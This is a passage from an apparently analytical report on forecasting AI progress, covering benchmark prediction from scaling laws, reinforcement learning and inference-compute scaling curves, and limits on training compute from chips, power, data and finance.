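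The GPT-4 Technical Report gives an example of a trend that did not continue. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by the odds at the time rather than by the outcome. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so anyone extending the earlier results would have predicted the wrong direction.

### Prediction across model families

OpenAI could train its own small models to make such predictions. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for a method that outsiders could use with existing models. They collected benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes built by the same recipe.

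Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. In a principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few combined ones, a single component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores and three accounted for about 97%. The first was roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, while the second and third emphasised reasoning and programming. Within each model family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how much capability they got from a given amount of compute.

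Ruan and colleagues then fitted S-shaped curves relating these components to scores on harder tests. They used 47 weaker models, none trained with more than 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, to predict the results of 30 stronger ones. Four of the tests were tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. With so many models plotted, the supposed jumps appeared as steep but smooth curves, and models scoring only slightly above chance were often enough to locate the steep part. Predictions based on training compute alone were much worse, because the same amount of compute produces different results in different model families.

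They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, whose performance the curves predicted well. In another test, they used results from weaker models to predict how GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks over many rounds of action. That prediction weighted programming ability heavily.

However, the method applies directly only to models that have already been built, because it predicts GPT-4's score as an agent from GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests. To forecast an unbuilt model, one must first predict its simpler scores from planned compute, which requires knowing how efficient the new model family will be. The agent result is also based on very few strong models. On one of the two agent benchmarks, GPT-4 was the only model held back for testing.

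### Clean trends on a minority of tests

Scores on individual tasks are much less regular than the averages that Gadre and colleagues predicted. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined the 46 individual tasks in the same data and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly, as the usual formula requires. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, varied too much to fit, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

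Small choices in the experiment could change the pattern. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that also appeared in another project. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one project and followed a clean trend in the other. The projects differed in the models' design, the wording of the questions and the number of answer options. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets appeared better for a given task.

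The 39% figure makes task scores look somewhat more irregular than they are. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as clean only if its score followed a straight line after they transformed the loss. Some tasks they classed as sudden rises fit an S-shaped curve better. These tasks do follow a pattern, though it is hard to extrapolate from the flat part of the curve. Some other irregularities may come from noisy tests or from models that cover too narrow a range of loss, as happened with one reading test in the second project. Even so, a forecaster cannot assume that a particular skill will behave like the average.

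Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, obtained more encouraging results by leaving out loss altogether. The team, at Apple, trained models in 130 experiments, with up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−log Q = A/Cᵅ

Here Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy was first rescaled so that guessing scores zero. The form is close to the one OpenAI used for GPT-4 and produces an S-shaped curve. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, accuracy that starts at 1% rises to 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and then 87%.

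Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over the twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points, but the error on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reached 5.6 points. In a direct comparison, the formula had an average relative error of about 2%, against 6% to 7% for two-step methods. The two-step curves often fitted the smaller runs more closely but predicted the larger runs less accurately, which they attributed to errors in the predicted loss growing in the second step.

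These are good results, but they involve extrapolating only a short distance under controlled conditions. All the models used the same training recipe, and the team excluded small models that scored less than 5 points above chance because their results were too erratic. Compute also predicts a skill only if the training data cover it. When the researchers switched to a dataset of general web text, performance on mathematics and programming fell to about chance, regardless of compute.

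### Forecasts that use more than average loss

Two studies from 2026 try to recover information that averaging the loss removes. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast the benchmark scores of other neural networks, using 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. For a new run, it takes the benchmark scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of training.

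The network's mean absolute error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. The logistic curves had an advantage, because the researchers gave them the true later loss instead of making them predict it. A simpler version of the network that used only past scores also beat the logistic curves on nine of the ten main benchmarks. For a training run already under way, a benchmark's past scores seem to predict its later scores better than the true later loss does.

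When Hu and colleagues tested model families with different data and designs, the logistic curves' error was about four times as large as on repeat runs of familiar models. The neural predictor did much better, but it needs early scores from the run it is forecasting. A developer can therefore use it to help decide whether to continue a run, but an outsider can't use it to predict how next year's model will perform.

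*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predicted each next token in worked solutions written by experts, which in these experiments were stronger AI models. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still recognise the right next step given the earlier ones, so this measure can show progress while the benchmark score is still at chance.

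They combined several such measures to rank 18 models on six difficult benchmarks. The ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual order, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For loss on general web text, the correlation was only 0.36. This is compatible with the finding of Du and colleagues that models with equal loss perform equally well, because they held the training text, the tokens and the design fixed, while these 18 models came from six families with different training methods. Loss is a good guide to skill only when models share the same training recipe.

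Patel and colleagues also forecast the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model at the end of pretraining, using only results from the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps. Across ten benchmarks, their typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. But on OpenBookQA, a science test, the forecast from compute was almost exactly right, while theirs missed by 6.9 points. The experiment covered a single training run of one model, so it does not establish that the method can predict large models' scores from small models' results.

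### What happens when training methods change

A forecast for the whole industry must account for training recipes that change every few months. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters using about 7,000 models, many of them refined after pretraining by different developers. For each of six benchmarks and each level of pretraining compute, they estimated what they call the capability boundary, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark and 42% on GPQA.

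To test whether the boundaries held over time, the researchers divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted an S-shaped curve to each period and compared it with the next period's models. If a curve still held, about 2% of the newer models should have scored above it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of that figure. In mathematics the boundary kept rising, so a forecast from compute alone would have been too low. Models that had only been pretrained were near the boundary on tests of knowledge but far below it in mathematics and instruction-following, where later training makes more difference.

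The evidence for stability on the other four benchmarks is limited. The later periods lasted only three months each, and the researchers compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so they did not test extrapolation to larger models. Across all six benchmarks, the S-shaped curves missed the intended share by 2.2 percentage points on average, only modestly better than the 3.6 points for a constant that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of recipe could raise a boundary without any increase in pretraining compute.

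Benchmark forecasts are thus most reliable when they predict an average over many tests for a model that is only modestly larger than those already measured and uses the same recipe. It is then reasonable to expect an error of a few percentage points. Long-range forecasts of single tests are much riskier. They succeeded for GPT-4 and Llama 3, but OpenAI chose problems its small models could already solve, and Meta had stronger models to complete its curve. Forecasts have the weakest support when the recipe changes, as it usually does for the next frontier model. The second premise therefore justifies expecting most scores to rise with a large increase in compute, but not naming the model that will first acquire a particular skill.

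## Scaling reinforcement learning and thinking time

In late 2024, developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning and on inference compute, which was a major change in approach. Each has its own scaling curve, with a much shorter record than the pretraining curve.

### How a model learns to reason

In RL on mathematics, a model attempts the same problem several times, and the training program makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) used 48 problems per training step, with 16 attempts at each. A correct attempt scored 1 and an incorrect one −1, and the program subtracted the problem's average score from each. If four of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is −0.5, so before any rescaling the correct attempts get a weight of +1.5 and the rest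 get −0.5. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

This training also helps a model use long chains of thought well. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* gives an early example in which the reasoning model wrote chains about 30 times longer than its base model's, and the extra length improved performance much more than the training did at a fixed length. Users can also put inference compute into many separate attempts and take the most common answer, or into several agents working in parallel.

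### The curves published with o1

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) plotted the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for high-school students, against RL compute in one graph and inference compute in another. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line in both. GPT-4o, an earlier model without this RL training, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000.

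More attempts also helped in programming. A version of o1 with extra programming training scored 213 points on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics when it was allowed 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

OpenAI removed the numbers from the logarithmic horizontal axes of the AIME graphs. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that a straight line on such a graph means equal gains in accuracy require exponentially more compute.

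In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg converted the improvement into an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores on a benchmark. They then compared the compute that the curve predicted for o1's score with GPT-4o's compute, assuming that o1 was GPT-4o with reasoning training added. On GPQA Diamond, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1.

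Estimates for other benchmarks and for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could answer with or without extended thinking, Ho and Berg could roughly divide the gain between reasoning training and longer thinking. They found that the two contributed about equally, which would make each worth a factor of about three. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so part of the gain they assigned to training probably came from longer answers.

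Ho and Berg describe several features of their method as "quite suspicious". They had few models to work with, they had to guess which base model lay behind each reasoning model, and they ignored other improvements made at the same time. About 10% of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models did little better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. Most benchmark tasks have checkable answers, which suit RL best, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates the gain on ordinary work.

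### Fitting an S-curve to reinforcement learning

OpenAI's graphs showed that RL compute improved results, but an outsider could not use them to forecast a particular run. Khatri and colleagues set out to make such forecasts possible, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. A GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip. They fitted this formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the success rate the model approaches with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. These constants apply to one model trained on one set of data.

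The researchers held back 1,000 mathematics problems from training and tested the model on them every 100 training steps. When fitting a curve to the results, they left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the success rate rose too quickly to fit the pattern. In the main test, they fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued training to 100,000. The later results closely followed the curve. The results for a larger mixture-of-experts model also followed the curve when they fitted it to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 45,000.

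They chose an S-curve after a power law of the form R = A − D/Cᴮ, where D is another constant, gave poor forecasts. When they fitted the power law to the long run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, it gave a ceiling of 100%, but performance levelled off near 65%. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered that ceiling to 74%. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times. Under a power law, each doubling of compute brings a smaller gain than the last, but in RL the gains can grow before they shrink. The two formulas become almost identical at high compute, so the choice matters most when forecasting from early in the run.

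The middle of an S-curve can be misleading, as an invented example shows. A model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 65% and reaches the halfway point at 5,000 GPU-hours, with B = 1. The last column extends a straight line through the first three results on a logarithmic axis.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Success on the S-curve | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| 5,000 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
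| 20,000 | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| 80,000 | 62.9% | 68.5% |
| 320,000 | 64.5% | 79.0% |

The first three results give no hint of a ceiling, and the straight line soon passes it.

The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. In an early version of their method, Khatri and colleagues raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% just by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Allowing longer chains of thought slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, while small training batches did better early on but fell behind later. Other changes mostly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. If performance levels off, it may therefore mean only that one recipe has reached its ceiling, and a better recipe, a larger model or new training problems can raise performance further.

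These forecasts are good but short-range. The main test extended the curve by a factor of two, whereas Marin predicted pretraining loss across a factor of 300. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Three repeat runs suggested a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for the ceiling, but this applies only to repeats of the same recipe.

### Results from 2026

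Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, fitted both curves, and continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, a model trained only on 48,000 mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line, while a copy that also trained on 5,000 programming problems levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

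The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning. RL on mathematics also lowered some scores in other fields, and the scores of two base models trained on the same problems often moved in opposite directions. A smooth curve for the trained skill is therefore weak evidence about other skills.

Forecasters also want to know how the scaling curve for RL depends on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, because they could train many small models and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, showed them examples of reasoning, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every correct move in a puzzle.

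Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after RL, and the relation became tighter as RL compute increased. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster during RL. As total compute grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed a similar relation between pretraining and RL. These results suggest that RL adds to the value of pretraining, though the models were far smaller than frontier models. Shen and colleagues used a straight line for most of their forecasts because their runs were too short to identify a ceiling.

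In both studies, RL often made a model more likely to succeed on one attempt without increasing the number of problems it could solve in many attempts. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues found that the base model usually solved more problems than the RL model when each had 1,024 attempts. But on a planning task called BoxNet, RL raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On hard chess puzzles, RL sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never produced, but it also reinforced wrong ones. This matters for forecasts because a user could already get some of the gain from RL by making many attempts with the base model and checking them.

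Frontier developers describe smoother progress but give less detail. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reported that success on training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and that accuracy on tasks not seen in training also improved smoothly. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic saw the same pattern on a wide variety of RL tasks, not only in mathematics contests. Neither company said how far these trends could be extrapolated.

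The best way to divide compute between model size and data may also be different in RL than in pretraining. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that, when training agents with ten times as much compute, it is best to use about 5.5 times as much data and a model only 1.8 times as large. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' pretraining rule, both would grow by a factor of about 3.2. The estimate comes from small compute budgets spanning a factor of 32, but it suggests that a shortage of varied tasks could hold back RL even when chips are plentiful.

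The longest extrapolation comes from outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports reliable forecasts across up to a hundredfold increase in compute. The researchers got this result after replacing average reward, which changed unevenly, with a score based on Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. As with benchmarks, the choice of measure affected how predictable progress looked.

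### Ord's case that RL is a poor bargain

In October 2025, Ord argued that RL improves models much less per unit of compute than longer thinking does. He based this on OpenAI's graphs for o1, in which a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. RL therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain, so matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later graph for o3, o1's successor, showed accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

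Ord attributes the poor returns to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pretraining it gets feedback on every token, but in RL it may get only one score for thousands of tokens. He estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

The early gains still required little extra compute, because RL started from such a small base. If RL compute rises from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025, and Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

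Ord then compared RL with the jumps between generations of GPT models, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier estimates suggested that a similar improvement would take about 1,000 times more inference compute. RL would need twice as many factors of ten, or a millionfold increase in compute, which Ord considered infeasible. He concluded that most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which raises the cost of every use of the model, whereas a company pays for training only once.

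### Denain's reply

Replying in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain agreed that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that more inference is often a better use of compute than more RL for problems a model can already solve. But he thought the 10,000-fold figure rested on too little evidence, because it came from a few points on graphs without numbers. He also noted that one of the recipes tested by Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of a standard one, although at much lower compute than o1 or o3. He added that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget, and that methods had probably improved since.

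The millionfold figure is especially sensitive to small errors in the slopes. If RL compute must grow by one and a half times as many factors of ten as inference compute, instead of twice as many, the figure falls from 1,000,000 to about 32,000. If a better training recipe doubled the RL slope, the figure would fall to 1,000. Even then, a company whose RL compute already equalled its pretraining compute would need about 500 times its current total training compute. Ord's argument against a full generational jump from RL alone therefore holds even if his estimate is far off, but his argument against smaller gains does not.

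Denain's other objection was that the cost of a given capability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost fell to about a third in eight months. Denain estimated that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year, but warned that cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in practice.

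Meta's results fit parts of both arguments. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long thinking during RL. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking longer and then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, which supports Denain's argument. It then lengthened its reasoning again and improved further, as Ord would expect.

Ord focuses mainly on the cost of the best performance available at a given time, while Denain describes falling costs for a fixed level of performance. Both can be right if developers keep using the savings to attempt harder tasks. In Denain's example, an AI system first completes a difficult task for $50,000, and the cost then falls tenfold each year, reaching $500 after two years. A forecast of when AI will first be able to do a task may therefore be correct even if most people can't afford to use it for that task until years later.

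### Forecasting from a new curve

Nobody could have derived the o1 curves from pretraining curves alone, because the pretraining formulas include model size, data and training compute but have no term for RL or thinking time. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model. If so, a forecast based only on pretraining compute would have predicted no improvement among them.

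People who knew the research had better clues. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with the kind of RL used in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. That description appeared after o1, so it is weak evidence of what outsiders could have known. It was reasonable to expect someone to try the combination, but harder to predict when it would work or how much it would help.

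A forecaster who looked only at general progress and missed the change would have made a significant but not disastrous error. With training compute growing about fourfold a year, a gain equivalent to ten times the pretraining compute is worth about 20 months of growth. The error would have been zero at the low end of Ho and Berg's range and more than three years at the high end. Forecasts of mathematics scores could have been much further off than forecasts of an average over many skills.

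The share of the compute budget that a new kind of scaling currently uses is a good guide to how long its rapid growth can last. Epoch AI used this approach in its 2025 article *How far can reasoning models scale*. OpenAI had increased RL compute about tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. Epoch AI estimated that if this pace continued, RL would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year, and its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year. At those rates, a training stage that starts at 1% of the frontier's compute would catch up in about ten months. Grok 4 seems to have reached parity even sooner, but companies disclose too little to check other models.

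The initial ratio of RL to pretraining compute was also uncertain. Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75% for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, while Epoch AI estimated about 20% for the related R1. When RL compute grows this fast, a fivefold difference in the starting ratio changes the time it takes to match pretraining compute by only a few months, but it greatly changes estimates of how much performance each unit of compute added.

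Forecasters should also fit several curve shapes and treat the differences between their predictions as part of the uncertainty. For language models, the public tests justify extending an RL curve by a factor of two or three if the training recipe stays the same, though with less confidence if the task changes. A forecast should state how much inference compute the model may use, because a model can score very differently with one attempt than with a thousand.

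Reasoning gains are also easy to count twice. Ho and Berg treat reasoning as an efficiency gain, which would raise effective compute about tenfold, while Ord treats RL and inference as separate inputs with their own returns. A forecast can use either method, but adding the tenfold gain to a separate RL curve would count some of the improvement twice. Existing estimates of software progress are not enough to determine how much to add because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, they do not fully capture improvements made after pretraining.

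Finally, a forecaster needs to allow for new methods whose scaling curves do not exist yet. One way is to extrapolate measured capability directly, since past scores already include the effects of earlier changes in method. However, the record contains few such changes, and Epoch AI's capability index rose faster after reasoning models appeared, which shows that a new method can change the trend itself.

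## Whether training can keep scaling: chips, data, money and returns

Scaling laws relate compute to results, but a forecaster still has to estimate how much compute developers will have. The third premise of the forecasting argument is that compute and the other inputs to training grow at known rates.

### How fast the inputs have grown

Training compute for notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned. Extending the trend in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 fairly accurately. The largest run with a known estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

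Most of the growth in training compute came from using more chips at once. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs contributed about a third of the growth after 2018, and that better chips contributed less. Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who trains for too long falls behind rivals who start later with better chips and methods. Frontier runs seem to have settled at around two months, so developers must now add chips faster to keep compute growing at the old rate.

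The latest growth rates, from Epoch AI's *AI scaling* and its related pages, differ considerably.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | about 5x | since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | about 6x | 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | about 2.5x | since 2024 |
| Computing power of the largest AI data centre | about 3.3x | since August 2024 |
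| Anthropic's spending on compute | about 4x | 2023 to 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | about 3x | estimate of November 2026 |

The surge in 2023 came as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

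### Power and chips

If training compute keeps growing at its past rate, the largest models of 2030 will use about 10²⁹ FLOP. *AI in 2030* estimates that a run of this size would need about 10 gigawatts of electricity, which only the largest power plants generate. Developers could spread the run over several sites and add power quickly with solar panels and batteries or with gas turbines that bypass the grid. According to the study, runs above a few gigawatts may still be unmanageable by 2030.

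A lack of power has not stopped the largest developers from expanding so far. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 GW two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. A single 10 GW run in 2030 therefore looks physically possible, but the data centres would cost about $380 billion up front at 2026 prices. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion.

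Chip supply is a tighter limit. In 2025, a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it ran. *AI in 2030* expected that capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and runs stay the same length, one run would use about 72% of world capacity by 2030. But capacity roughly tripled in 2025, and if it keeps growing at that pace, the share in 2030 would be 19%.

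Leading developers can also increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for a while, by taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example of two companies that start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow little faster than the world's supply. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in 2026, a sign that they are already scarce.

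### Text, repeated text and synthetic data

Training sets for frontier language models have grown 2.7-fold a year. *AI in 2030* estimates the stock of public human-written text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and predicts that developers will exhaust it before 2030, perhaps before 2027.

At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP would have about 29 trillion parameters and need about 580 trillion tokens. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than this ratio implies, because small models are cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same compute would require about 1,800 trillion tokens, more than the whole estimated stock of text.

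Developers can stretch the supply by training on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using models with up to 9 billion parameters. They found that up to four passes over a dataset worked almost as well as the same amount of new text. Their formula for the value of repeated data is:

effective data = U × [1 + r(1 − e^(−R/r))]

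U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and r is a fitted constant of about 15.4. Five passes are worth about 4.5 times the unique data and ten are worth 7.8 times, with a limit of about 16 times for any number of passes. *65T tokens doesn't get you to 1e26 FLOP with 100B active params?*, a forum comment, applies the same idea to a frontier model and estimates that five passes over 30 trillion tokens would be almost as good as 150 trillion unique tokens. Repetition could therefore delay the data limit by a few years at past growth rates, but not remove it.

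Images, video and audio might expand the stock of data tenfold or more, though it is uncertain how much they would improve a model's other skills. Models can also generate synthetic data, which has no fixed stock. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year. Most of that output would teach a model little that it didn't already know, so developers need a way to select the useful part. In mathematics and programming they can check answers automatically and keep the correct ones. *AI in 2030* estimates that DeepSeek's R1 turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written material into trillions of tokens for RL.

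Synthetic data eases the data limit but requires more compute, because models must generate many attempts and other programs must check them. It helps least in fields where answers are hard to check. Better selection of ordinary text also reduces the amount needed. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found in small pretraining experiments that improvements in public datasets since 2019 had saved more compute than improvements in model recipes.

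### Money

*AI in 2030* projects that the hardware for a frontier training run in 2030 would cost about $200 billion if the trend continues. Total spending on AI infrastructure has already passed that. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on it in 2026, although some of this pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend more on borrowing.

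Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI infrastructure. Anthropic announced a $50 billion American infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, about $35 billion of it for chips and $15 billion for five data centres. Broadcom, which profits from the chip sales, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. Investors lent another $4.5 billion at 8.5%, without Broadcom's support and with a lower priority for repayment.

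Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Revenue growth has since strengthened that conclusion. In the year to August 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion, and Anthropic's reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number*. But suppliers' guarantees of Anthropic's debt concentrate risk, because a fall in demand for AI would hurt Anthropic and those suppliers at the same time.

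Investment becomes harder to sustain later in the decade. Epoch AI estimates that total AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers can no longer take chips from others, quadrupling their compute each year would require total spending to more than double annually. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 7% of current world output. Such spending would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

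This does not rule out a run of 10²⁹ FLOP. If Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, growth of about 2.7-fold a year would reach that level by the end of 2030. Even if spending stopped rising, companies would keep adding chips to their existing stock, and the chips would keep improving. The financial evidence therefore suggests that growth in compute will slow around the end of the decade, and that a sudden stop is much less likely.

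### The argument over a scaling wall

In November 2024 the debate shifted from whether developers could keep scaling to whether scaling still worked. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic too. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another AI company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In December he told a conference that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because compute was growing but there was only one internet to train on.

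People used the word "wall" for several problems. More compute might stop lowering loss as the scaling laws predict. Loss might keep falling while performance on useful tasks improved less than hoped. Or scaling might work as before but become harder to pay for and supply. *AI in 2030* found little public evidence that the scaling laws had stopped holding, but good evidence that scaling had become harder.

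GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm the reports. It used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

GPT-4.5 looked better on benchmarks. It scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, whereas past models had gained about 14% for each tenfold increase in compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* extrapolated a trend from eight Llama 3 models, all released by Meta within eight months, and found GPT-4.5 on or above it. GPT-4.5 was disappointing mainly by comparison with reasoning models, which had improved much more cheaply.

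OpenAI then broke its pattern of increasing training compute a hundredfold between generations. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to reasoning training, which had made a roughly tenfold saving in pretraining possible. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a larger model, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and its competitors were catching up.

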